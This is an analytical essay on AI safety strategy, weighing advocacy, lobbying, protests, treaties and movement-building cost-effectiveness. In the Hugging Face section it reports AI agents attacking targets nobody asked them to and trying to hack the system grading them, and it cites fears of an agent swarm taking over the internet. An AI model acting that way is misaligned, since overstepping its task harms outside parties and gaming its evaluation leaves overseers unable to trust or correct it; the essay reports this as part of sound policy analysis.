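California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens takes the near miss as a sign that success isn't far away. Someone more pessimistic could say that influence over legislators is of little use if one official can undo it, and that only public pressure would have made the veto politically damaging. California then enacted SB 53, a more modest law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies.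 Dickens likes rules that make such policies binding because they stop a company from deleting a requirement it has failed to meet, but he doesn't think they are strong enough to prevent extinction.

Supporters of quiet work and campaigners who think officials pass only what industry can tolerate should both have expected a modest law, so SB 53 is weak evidence for either view. The law's value depends partly on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and had the impression that they do more often than not, as early environmental protections did, but he also found counterexamples.

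A study by Muñoz and colleagues compared lobbying and protest directly. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), they found that US states with more climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after controlling for how liberal or conservative residents were. The number of environmental lobbying organisations had no significant effect.

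This seems to favour public campaigns, but the study is observational, and the fund that summarises it supports climate activists. People may have protested more in states that were already moving away from coal. The number of organisations is also a poor measure of lobbying, because one skilled group with friends in the legislature may achieve more than ten without any. The comparison with AI is loose at best, because every state has power stations and cars, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI and a federal law could cover all of them.

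### The case for a public campaign

Dickens prefers advocacy to research because far fewer people do it. His report cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. According to its summary, turning safety ideas into policy gets less than 10% as much funding as research. If the two were equally promising, the next dollar might do about ten times as much good in advocacy. But donors may have neglected advocacy because they think it doesn't work.

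Dickens also argues that policy research works best over 10 to 20 years, as experts slowly reach a consensus, and that AI that transforms society will probably come sooner. His main proposals, talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, don't depend on his support for a pause. He notes that AI regulation was unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration but popular with the public. If he is right, that is a reason to move from quiet lobbying to public advocacy, because officials who disagree with experts may still listen to voters.

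Dickens thinks much past advocacy backfired because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be. He wants advocates to talk about how dangerous AI is instead. He also says he doesn't understand why some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was strong public support. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025), one of the statement's organisers, used it to divide the field into two camps. He describes Camp A as people who want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think someone will build it anyway, and Camp B as people who don't want a race. Members of both camps, including Amodei and OpenAI's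 Sam Altman, had signed a short 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, but none signed.

He wanted politicians to stop seeing the debate as one between supporters and opponents of AI. One commenter feared that naming two sides would harden them and leave less room for intermediate views. The commenter also noted that Camp B combines people who never want superintelligence with people who would accept it once it was safe. Others replied that these two groups want the same thing for now, and that any ban could later be lifted.

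Another commenter proposed a third group, who are unsure whether anyone can align superintelligence or stop the race and so want to fund work on both. Someone dismissed this group as "fake", arguing that most people who claim to hold the position actually support racing. The position is still coherent, because if each strategy loses value as more people join it, an uncertain donor may do best by dividing the money.

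An OpenAI employee declined to sign for a different reason. Nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or on how working towards it differs from ordinary AI development, and the employee expected a ban to drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark thinks lawyers can settle definitions once there is enough political will. Many laws come about this way, but even a perfect definition would not remove the worry about secrecy, which depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden project.

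Some people also objected to requiring public support. One had signed the 2023 statement but pointed out that many people once opposed the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and unleaded petrol. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that campaigners for a ban describe the treaty they want but not how governments would reach it, given war in Europe and tension over Taiwan. This objection to p would have much less force if someone described a plausible route to a treaty, so it is closer to a crux than most of the argument about labels.

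Tegmark expected people in Camp A to favour self-regulation over binding standards. A year later Amodei still rejected a pause, which fits Tegmark's division, but he also wanted a law that could block a dangerous training run. Lifland doesn't fit neatly into either camp because his approach would depend on how the Chinese government responded. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement to slow down. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

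### What protests have achieved

It is hard to tell whether protests raise support for a cause or happen where support is already high, so the best studies of protest use the weather. Organisers often cancel protests when it rains, so unexpected rain reduces protest in some places almost at random. Researchers can then compare later votes or opinions in places where it rained with those where it didn't.

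*Do protests work?*, whose author discloses a donation to the protest group PauseAI US, reviews five natural experiments on protests. The most convincing study of voting covers the protests held on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Across 2,758 counties, rain that day lowered the Republican share of the vote in a later election by 1.04 percentage points. The researchers repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none showed such a large effect. The protests seem to have brought more Republicans to the polls without changing other voters' minds.

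*Do protests work?* also covers the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. In places where it rained that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys taken between 1977 and 1993, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on other days predicted neither outcome. The evidence that pollution explains the birth defects is weaker, because only one of the five pollutants the researchers measured showed a significant change.

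A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed the same kind of check. In six of nine comparison periods, rain appeared to affect the vote, and in one of them, a month before the protests began, the effect was nearly as large as during the protests. The review therefore left this study out of its combined estimates:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, or a close substitute, after nonviolent protests | 1.59 points | 0.48 |
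| The same, with violent protests included | 1.06 points | 0.78 |
| Public support for the protesters' aims | 2.68 points | 2.32 |

Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero. It combines three studies, one of which measured opinion rather than votes. The second is lower because violent protests in the 1960s reduced votes for the protesters' side. Psyche's *Most protests fail. What are activists doing right when they win?* credits the violent protests of 1968 with tipping that year's presidential election to Richard Nixon.

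A 1.6-point swing can decide a close election, but AI campaigners need a law, so the swing helps them only if a candidate has promised to pass one. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* finds moderate evidence that protests affect opinion and voting, but mixed evidence that they affect policy. A critic in the discussion of *Protest movements* objected that the organisation graded its evidence by the number of studies supporting each conclusion. *Do protests work?* looked only at natural experiments and still found the organisation's main claims well supported, though sometimes overstated.

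Earth Day is probably the closest of these cases to AI, because it was a broad campaign about a technological danger rather than an attempt to elect one party. But people could see and smell pollution in 1970, while the worst harms from AI haven't happened. The Tea Party is a worse fit because its protests helped by raising turnout for one party, which could hurt a campaign that needs votes from both. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. If one party adopted the campaign as its own, more of that party's supporters might vote, but the campaign might lose the votes of the other party's senators.

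All these studies also concern movements that had already grown large. The comparison between rainy and dry counties shows what more protesters add to a successful movement, but it can't show how often small movements succeed. That probability may matter more to someone deciding whether to join a protest outside Anthropic, like the one on 19 November.

Dickens expects that if peaceful protests don't backfire, milder kinds of advocacy won't either, though he says he has no direct evidence for this. This is a reasonable guess about public opinion, but it is less persuasive about relations with officials, who may stop taking calls from an organisation that has embarrassed them.

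### Earlier bans and moratoria

Opponents of a ban often say that nobody can stop a useful technology. In the discussion of Tegmark's essay, one commenter responded by citing the moratorium on recombinant DNA research associated with the 1975 Asilomar conference. Although no law required it, biologists held back from certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. The commenter also mentioned the guidelines that space agencies follow to avoid contaminating other planets.

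These cases show that strong agreement among experts can restrain research for a while. They are weaker precedents for AI because the biologists gave up little money and could soon resume their experiments, and a spacecraft engineer who sterilises a probe doesn't lose a market to a rival who skips the procedure. Tegmark compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Drug companies comply despite intense competition, which partly answers the objection about money. But regulators can test a medicine on volunteers before its release, and nobody knows how to run an equivalent trial for superintelligence.

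The critic from Camp A suggested the New START treaty on nuclear weapons and the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme as more modest models. Both included inspections, which an AI treaty would also need. The United States left the Iran agreement three years after signing it, so even a carefully negotiated deal may not last as long as the slowdown Lifland wants.

No one in this exchange counted how many proposed bans had failed, so their examples show that restraint is possible under certain conditions, but not how often it succeeds.

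### What the Hugging Face attack changed

Richard Ngo hoped that a frightening but survivable accident would make governments turn to prepared experts. An early test came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

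The attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that researchers have better models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and colleagues held the same view in 2022 about when time is valuable, but Amodei draws a more cautious conclusion from it.

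Companies responded within weeks. Besides the pauses at OpenAI, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. People who favour working within companies should have expected a quick response like this, but so should people who think companies act when their reputation is in danger. The commitment to evaluators is somewhat better evidence for the first group, because outsiders with access to a company's staff and records can reveal embarrassing facts. The commitment's value depends on how much the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

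Governments did less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

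The response to the attack is slight evidence against the view that a visible accident would quickly produce binding rules. Two months after the attack became public, the main American response was an accord that no court can enforce, and at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. Supporters of quiet policy work can fairly say that their ideas were at least available, since the accord and Amodei's proposals both use the language of outside evaluation. Campaigners can say that officials chose a voluntary accord because they faced too little pressure. The accord is consistent with both accounts, and also with the view that governments simply follow industry.

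A small accident is also weak evidence about what would happen after a large one. Ngo had much bigger shocks in mind, and most voters lost nothing when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that senators were calling for action on AI by late November. If they pass a strong law in 2027, the attack may look more important than it does now.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should have so much say in the response. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company benefits from rules that preserve the current order. Amodei might have written the September essay out of sincere concern or, as Karpf suspects, to protect Anthropic's lead, and we can't tell which from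 the essay alone. If Amodei supported rules that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, that would be better evidence of his sincerity.

### Whether rivals would slow down

Every route to a slowdown eventually depends on other developers. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the September essay, which is more agreement than people who think the race is unstoppable should have expected. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse but do little about AI that speeds up its own development inside a company.

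Little changed over the next two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The releases don't break Amodei's promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, but they support the campaigners' prediction that companies would keep competing while they discussed slowing down.

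Companies also lack an agreed way to measure how fast they are developing AI. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining and proposed using them to measure the pace of development. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. An agreement would be easier to keep if each company could see that the others were keeping it, but someone would still have to check the numbers under either proposal.

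China is the harder case. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This reaction fits the view that China would never slow down, but it is weak evidence for that view because the plan also called for keeping restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It is also little help in predicting how Beijing would respond to Lifland's proposal, in which the United States stops first to show that it is serious.

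How much this matters depends on how long the delay has to be. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even the extra year or two he hopes for could use up the whole lead. That is one reason he wants to keep the chip restrictions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, which is longer than any lead of this size. If he is right, a slowdown by American companies alone would fail even if they all kept their promises, and the most valuable work would be whatever makes a deal with China more likely.

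## Cost-effectiveness models of movement-building

Safety research, lobbying and treaty negotiations all need people, so someone who wants to reduce existential risk could recruit others instead of doing this work themselves. The usual case for recruiting is the multiplier argument: a person who recruits two others like themselves adds twice as much work as they could have done alone.

Asya Bergal funds recruitment and training at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, she compares spending a little time working directly on the problem with spending it bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career. In her comparison, bringing in the friend almost doubles what the recruiter achieves over a lifetime.

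The multiplier shrinks if recruits would have joined anyway, do worse work than the recruiter, or arrive too late. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in two people who each work for ten years, 20 years in total. If each had a 75% chance of joining anyway, recruiting added only five of those years on average. If recruits are half as productive as the recruiter, the five years are worth 2.5 of the recruiter's own. If AI develops so fast that later work is worth 40% as much as work done now, the total falls to one year, which is what the recruiter could have done directly.

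Growth can also change a movement's aims, because new members may care about different problems or want to drop unpopular ideas. In *Movement development*, Wiblin (2015) made the strongest case he could against growth in effective altruism, citing such risks and the cost of recruiting. Pace's preference for a narrow community over Ngo's broad one raises the same issue.

### How much one more member adds

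In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a simple model of when recruiting does more good than direct work. He describes people by how much they know about a movement (awareness) and how favourably they see it (inclination). Publicity, such as a stunt that many newspapers report, raises awareness. What he calls advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

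In the simplest case, the movement will eventually reach a fixed size, either because the work needs no more people or because nearly everyone accepts its ideas. New members then make it grow sooner without making it larger in the end:

**extra work = (eventual size − current size) × time gained**

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra members put it one day ahead of schedule. By the time it stops growing, that head start will have added 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 years, so each extra member is worth about 25 years of work. If the movement will stop at 20,000 members, each extra member is worth only about 2.5 years, and if it will reach ten million, about 2,500 years.

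The formula assumes that all the work up to the plateau is useful. If advanced AI arrives earlier, a new member's value depends on the movement's size at that point, because later growth comes too late to help. The movement in the example might have only 20,000 members by then, which would reduce a new member's value from 25 years to 2.5. Someone who expects advanced AI soon therefore has less reason to recruit, even if they are confident the movement would eventually become enormous.

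Cotton-Barratt also assumes that existing members cause most of the growth. If people come to AI safety mainly because of events such as the release of ChatGPT, one more member today makes much less difference.

Recruiting can backfire when it puts other people off. In another of his examples, a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million. A controversial opportunity would attract 300 people but shrink the pool of potential supporters by 1%. Taking it would put the movement's growth a month ahead, adding about 80,000 years of work, but the movement would end up with 10,000 fewer members. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the smaller membership would mean 200,000 fewer years of work. He therefore thinks movements that are likely to stay controversial should usually put improving inclination ahead of raising awareness.

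Cotton-Barratt estimated that bringing one more person into effective altruism was worth about $300,000 of direct work, but said his numbers were "basically pulled out of my head". He was especially uncertain about the movement's eventual size, with 10th and 90th percentiles of $250 million and $50 billion of work a year. Before his final discounts, a new member is worth about $17,000 at the low figure and $3.4 million at the high one.

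He thought a lack of credible direct work was holding back growth in existential risk reduction. If so, doing such work and explaining its value may be one of the best ways to recruit. In a 2017 foreword he added that larger movements are harder to coordinate, and that some problems may need only a small community of very well-placed people.

### From a programme's cost to research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains new researchers, published cost-effectiveness models of specific programmes. The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

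Other work counts for more or less than this. CAIS treats a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. It considers research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

**QARYs = role × ability × sum over years of (time spent × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)**

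A programme's benefit is this total with the programme minus the total without it. In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of the programme, those who succeed spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

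*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts from similar assumptions and replaces them one step at a time with estimates for real programmes. The table follows three of them: a student group at a top university, research stipends for undergraduates, and the Atlas Fellowship, which gave high-school students scholarships and a ten-day course.

| Estimated QARYs after each step | Student group ($350,000) | Stipends ($50,000) | Atlas ($9 million) |
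|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 | 28 | 130 |
| Chance of a research career, and role | 170 | 130 | 350 |
| Ability and relevance | 980 | 900 | 3,100 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, and time discount | 50 | 17 | 43 |
| **Final QARYs per million dollars** | **140** | **340** | **4.7** |

The final adjustment removes about 95% of the student group's benefit and even more of the others'. This is mostly because CAIS discounts research by 20% for each year until it happens, and most participants won't do any research for years. Atlas loses the most because its participants are the youngest, though its high cost per student was the main reason for its poor result.

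CAIS estimated that programmes for professionals were more cost-effective. Its models gave 390 QARYs per million dollars for a competition to detect trojans, 3,300 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 29,000 for a social event there. By comparison, they gave 170 for paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year and 35 for funding a PhD student for five years.

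The social event did so well because it cost only about $15 per person and attracted many professors. But its budget was only $5,200, and CAIS expected a larger budget to be less cost-effective. The result is a good reason to hold the event again, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to spend a million dollars.

### What CAIS knew and what it guessed

CAIS had good information about what its own programmes cost and roughly how many people took part, although its attendance figure for the social event was a rough estimate of how many stayed for more than five minutes. Most of the other inputs are judgements. To estimate how a programme changed people's research, CAIS asked practitioners with direct experience for their views, then weighted the answers by how relevant it thought each topic was. For example, it assumed that 2% of the research by scientists, professors and PhD students who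 entered the competition later shifted towards trojans, although nobody had surveyed them before and after. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to comment, so CAIS estimated their numbers itself and tried to err on the side of optimism.

A reader who checked the code behind *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* could find only ability scores of 1 for the directly funded researchers, although CAIS says it gave them ten times the average ability. The published result seems to include the factor of ten. A year of work at ten times the average ability, on a topic ten times as relevant, is worth 100 QARYs before discounts, close to the 84 CAIS reports for the scientist. If the scientist were only average, the comparison figure would fall from 170 to about 17 QARYs per million dollars. CAIS's discontinued summer course for undergraduates, at 19, would then look slightly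 more cost-effective than hiring the scientist.

The choice of discount rate is a single judgement that can matter a lot. CAIS chose 20% because new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early have more influence. Others think the most useful research will require more advanced models, so later work could be worth more. An undergraduate about to start their third year might finish a PhD in about eight years, so the table shows what a year of research that starts in eight years is worth now.

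| Value of research each year | Value now of a research year that begins in eight years |
|---|---|
| Falls by 30% | 0.06 |
| Falls by 20% (CAIS's choice) | 0.17 |
| Stays the same | 1 |
| Rises by 20% | 4.3 |

The highest value is about 75 times the lowest, and changing the rate can reverse the ranking of student and professional programmes. None of these rates accounts for a deadline. If AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment take over most safety research before a student recruit graduates, the student may have little left to do.

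Views about relevance matter even more. CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

### Surveys, training camps and videos

Bergal's team has better evidence on whether programmes change careers. In 2023 it surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding as one of the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

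These answers make it hard to believe that recruiting has no effect, but the survey left out people who attended a programme and then did something else. A programme may also be an important influence on someone who would have done similar work without it. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes said that a career grant and a fellowship had jumpstarted a career in AI governance, but that it would probably have happened eventually without them. If a programme brings someone's career forward by two years, it should get credit for two years of work, not the whole career.

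Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She says she has no rigorous way to compare movement-building with direct work, but thinks many of the people organisations such as METR are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to lead a recruitment organisation. She knows these programmes unusually well, but as their funder she has a reason to think highly of them.

Someone else tried to convert the results of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, into QARYs. Assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten years of research, they estimated that the camp would produce about 333 QARYs per million dollars. They then cut the estimate to about 75, without any new information about the camp, by applying CAIS's discount rate and assuming that only half of the participants became scientists. They noted that a three-year delay would halve that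 figure.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch evaluated media work in Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They collected data on channels' costs and viewing time, then multiplied viewing time by scores for audience quality, message fidelity and how well the message matched their own view of AI safety. The scores are largely judgement. To help rank the channels, Abramovitch also surveyed about 50 people, with questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was.

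They didn't measure what viewers did afterwards. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Mox nevertheless uses it to justify a new three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, estimating that each dollar buys about two hours of viewing, so $30,000 buys 60,000 hours. Videos would match AI Safety Camp if every 60,000 hours of viewing produced one new researcher, but viewing data can't show whether that happens.

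### Combining an estimate with a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take rough estimates of this kind literally. His GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) uses restaurant reviews as an example. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three good reviews could easily be luck.

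The website BeerAdvocate gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored about 3.97, and one with a hundred scored about 4.88. The extra reviews act as a prior, and their influence fades as real reviews come in.

A donor usually has one rough estimate of a charity's impact and no pile of reviews, so Karnofsky used the estimate's likely error to decide how far to trust it. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the revised estimate is a weighted average of the original estimate and the centre of the prior:

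**weight on the estimate = (prior standard deviation)² / ((prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²)**

Suppose a model estimates that a training programme is 100 times as cost-effective as a benchmark, such as paying a scientist directly. (CAIS's estimate for the social event is about 170 times its estimate for the scientist.) On a log10 scale, the benchmark is 0 and the programme is 2. Suppose also that the estimate has a standard error of 1 on this scale, so it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

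A donor whose prior is centred on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives the estimate a weight of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The revised value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on the log scale, or about 2.5 times the benchmark (10^0.4). The table compares this with other priors.

| Centre of the prior | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benchmark | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 times the benchmark |
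| Equal to the benchmark | 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| A tenth of the benchmark | 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 times |
| A tenth of the benchmark | 1 | 50% | 3.2 times |

The standard deviation reflects how much a donor expects programmes to differ. At 0.5, about 95% of programmes lie within a factor of ten of the centre, and at 1, about 95% lie within a factor of 100. Someone who shares Pace's belief that impact is heavy-tailed will therefore take a very high estimate more seriously. The centre also matters, and in the third row a donor who sees an estimate of 100 times the benchmark still prefers to pay the scientist.

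These revised estimates are medians. The averages are higher because the programme might be exceptionally good. They are about 4 times the benchmark in the first row and 38 times in the second, so the two donors disagree even more if they care about expected value.

David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, suggested that GiveWell and the charity Giving What We Can recommended different charities partly because they had different priors. He took an illustrative estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, or about $260 if they span only one. A wider spread makes the donor more sceptical here because Barry assumed the estimate described one of the best charities.

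Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has value X, with an error as large as X. The revised value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only 0.001, so very large claims count for less than modest ones. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates using priors, but replied that a bell curve is the wrong prior for cases like this. If extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve implies, donors should discount large claims less.

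Karnofsky doubted that donors could usually write down a good prior. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, the reference class could be similar charities, all health charities or everything people do to help others, and nobody has the averages for any of them. GiveWell therefore relied partly on intuition, which he thought could draw on much more information than a formula. He acknowledged that people can also use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

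### The optimizer's curse

Donors should be especially sceptical of an estimate they chose because it was the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the highest estimate has often been raised by error. In their example, which *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85.

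CAIS evaluated seven real programmes. If all seven were equally good and each estimate had an independent standard error of 1 on the log10 scale, the highest estimate would typically be about 22 times too high. The actual estimates are somewhat more spread out than such errors would usually produce, which suggests that the programmes differ, though seven estimates are weak evidence.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate a prior from the options themselves. A rough version of this analysis for the seven programmes gives a prior standard deviation of about 0.8. This cuts the estimate for the social event from 29,000 QARYs per million dollars to about 1,700, compared with about 290 for a typical programme.

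This calculation leaves the programmes in the same order because it assumes all the estimates are equally unreliable. If some involve more guesswork than others, a donor should shrink those further, which could change the order. A prior based on these seven results also can't correct a mistake that affects them all, such as a bad discount rate.

### Whether more research lowers the risk

CAIS's models are most useful for choosing between similar programmes. If two student groups attract similar people and have similar effects on their careers, the cheaper one is better whatever the right discount rate is. The models can't compare movement-building with policy work, because a QARY counts only research. They give a programme no credit for helping a student become a senator's adviser.

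Comparing the two requires an estimate of how much risk each QARY removes. The median answer to Bensinger's survey implied that each researcher-year in an enormous research effort would remove an average of 0.00001 percentage points of risk. If a QARY removes the same amount, the 140 QARYs produced by spending a million dollars on student groups would remove 0.0014 points. A policy group with the same budget could match this by adding 0.14 percentage points to the chance of passing a law that would remove one point of risk. The disagreement is still about p for policy work, which CAIS's data don't address.

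Someone who thinks safety research does more to speed up AI than to make it safe would give each QARY a negative value. The ranking would then reverse, because the programme that produced the most research per dollar would also do the most harm per dollar. The people whose work Bergal considers high-impact include a former Harvard student who led the university's AI safety group and later joined OpenAI. Nielsen, given his view of alignment research there, might count the same career as a harm done by the programme. Better data on what happens to recruits wouldn't resolve this, because Bergal and Nielsen could agree on where the student went and what he would have done otherwise, and still disagree about whether his work did good.

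## What leaders of the field say should get more resources

Cost-effectiveness models can't yet compare research, policy and recruitment on a common scale, but the people who run organisations in the field make that comparison whenever they hire someone or give a grant. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees what they thought should get more resources. They also asked about the size of the risk and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, even if employers weren't using it yet. Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public.

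| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Some of the spread in the first row comes from the wording. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give quite different numbers.

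The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a few people use AI to establish something like a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make civilisation good if it survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, which drew many of the respondents into the field, averaged −0.14.

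Respondents could also name up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people. If everyone had chosen three sub-fields at random, about 21%, or twelve people, would have chosen it.

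The −0.14 concerns a danger, misaligned takeover, while the tenth place concerns a kind of work, alignment research. The two are separate because a government could lower the risk of takeover by slowing AI down, without any new alignment research. One respondent wanted to treat a slowdown or pause as its own category and give it "much more".

Respondents could also rank technical research low without thinking it is ineffective. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than money. If so, another research grant may not achieve much. Attendees also disagreed about whether having AI do alignment research is a real strategy or just a prediction. Someone who expects it to work could think technical research matters more than anything else and still see little reason to hire more people for it. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*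 was about how much an enormous research effort could achieve at most, so the high hopes of 2021 and the low ranking of 2026 could both be right.

The date of the answers also matters, because respondents gave them five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown. One respondent had chosen sub-fields that would help society respond well to a "shot across the bow", a crisis short of an existential catastrophe. That person may have learned a good deal since then about how governments respond.

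### The split between early and late dates

Leaders' views on misaligned AI varied with when they expected AGI. Those who expected it in 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving the problem more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards giving it fewer. The average response favoured fewer resources, almost entirely because of the second group.

The obvious explanation is that a near deadline makes the problem more urgent. If AGI arrives in 2029, researchers have three years to learn how to control it, whereas someone who expects it in 2040 may think there is time to do other things first. The influence could also run the other way. Someone already convinced that misaligned AI is the main danger may come to expect AGI soon because they follow every new model closely and spend a lot of time with people who expect it soon. A third belief could also produce both answers.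 Someone who thinks that AI will rapidly improve itself has reason to expect both that AGI will arrive early and that people will struggle to control it.

All three explanations predict the same pattern, and these respondents answered only once, so we can't tell which is right. It would help to know whether people who changed their dates went on to change their priorities.

Expecting AI to transform society soon doesn't logically require favouring more work on misalignment either. Dickens thinks policy research is too slow to help in that case, and someone could say the same of a new programme of alignment research. The survey also gives a reason not to assume that timelines determine people's other beliefs. People with earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk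 estimates.

The choice of attendees may have hidden part of the link. A commenter on the results pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The few who do probably have some unusual reason to worry about AI. In a broader group, people who expect AGI late might be less worried than those at the summit who share that view.

### Who answered, and what they had read

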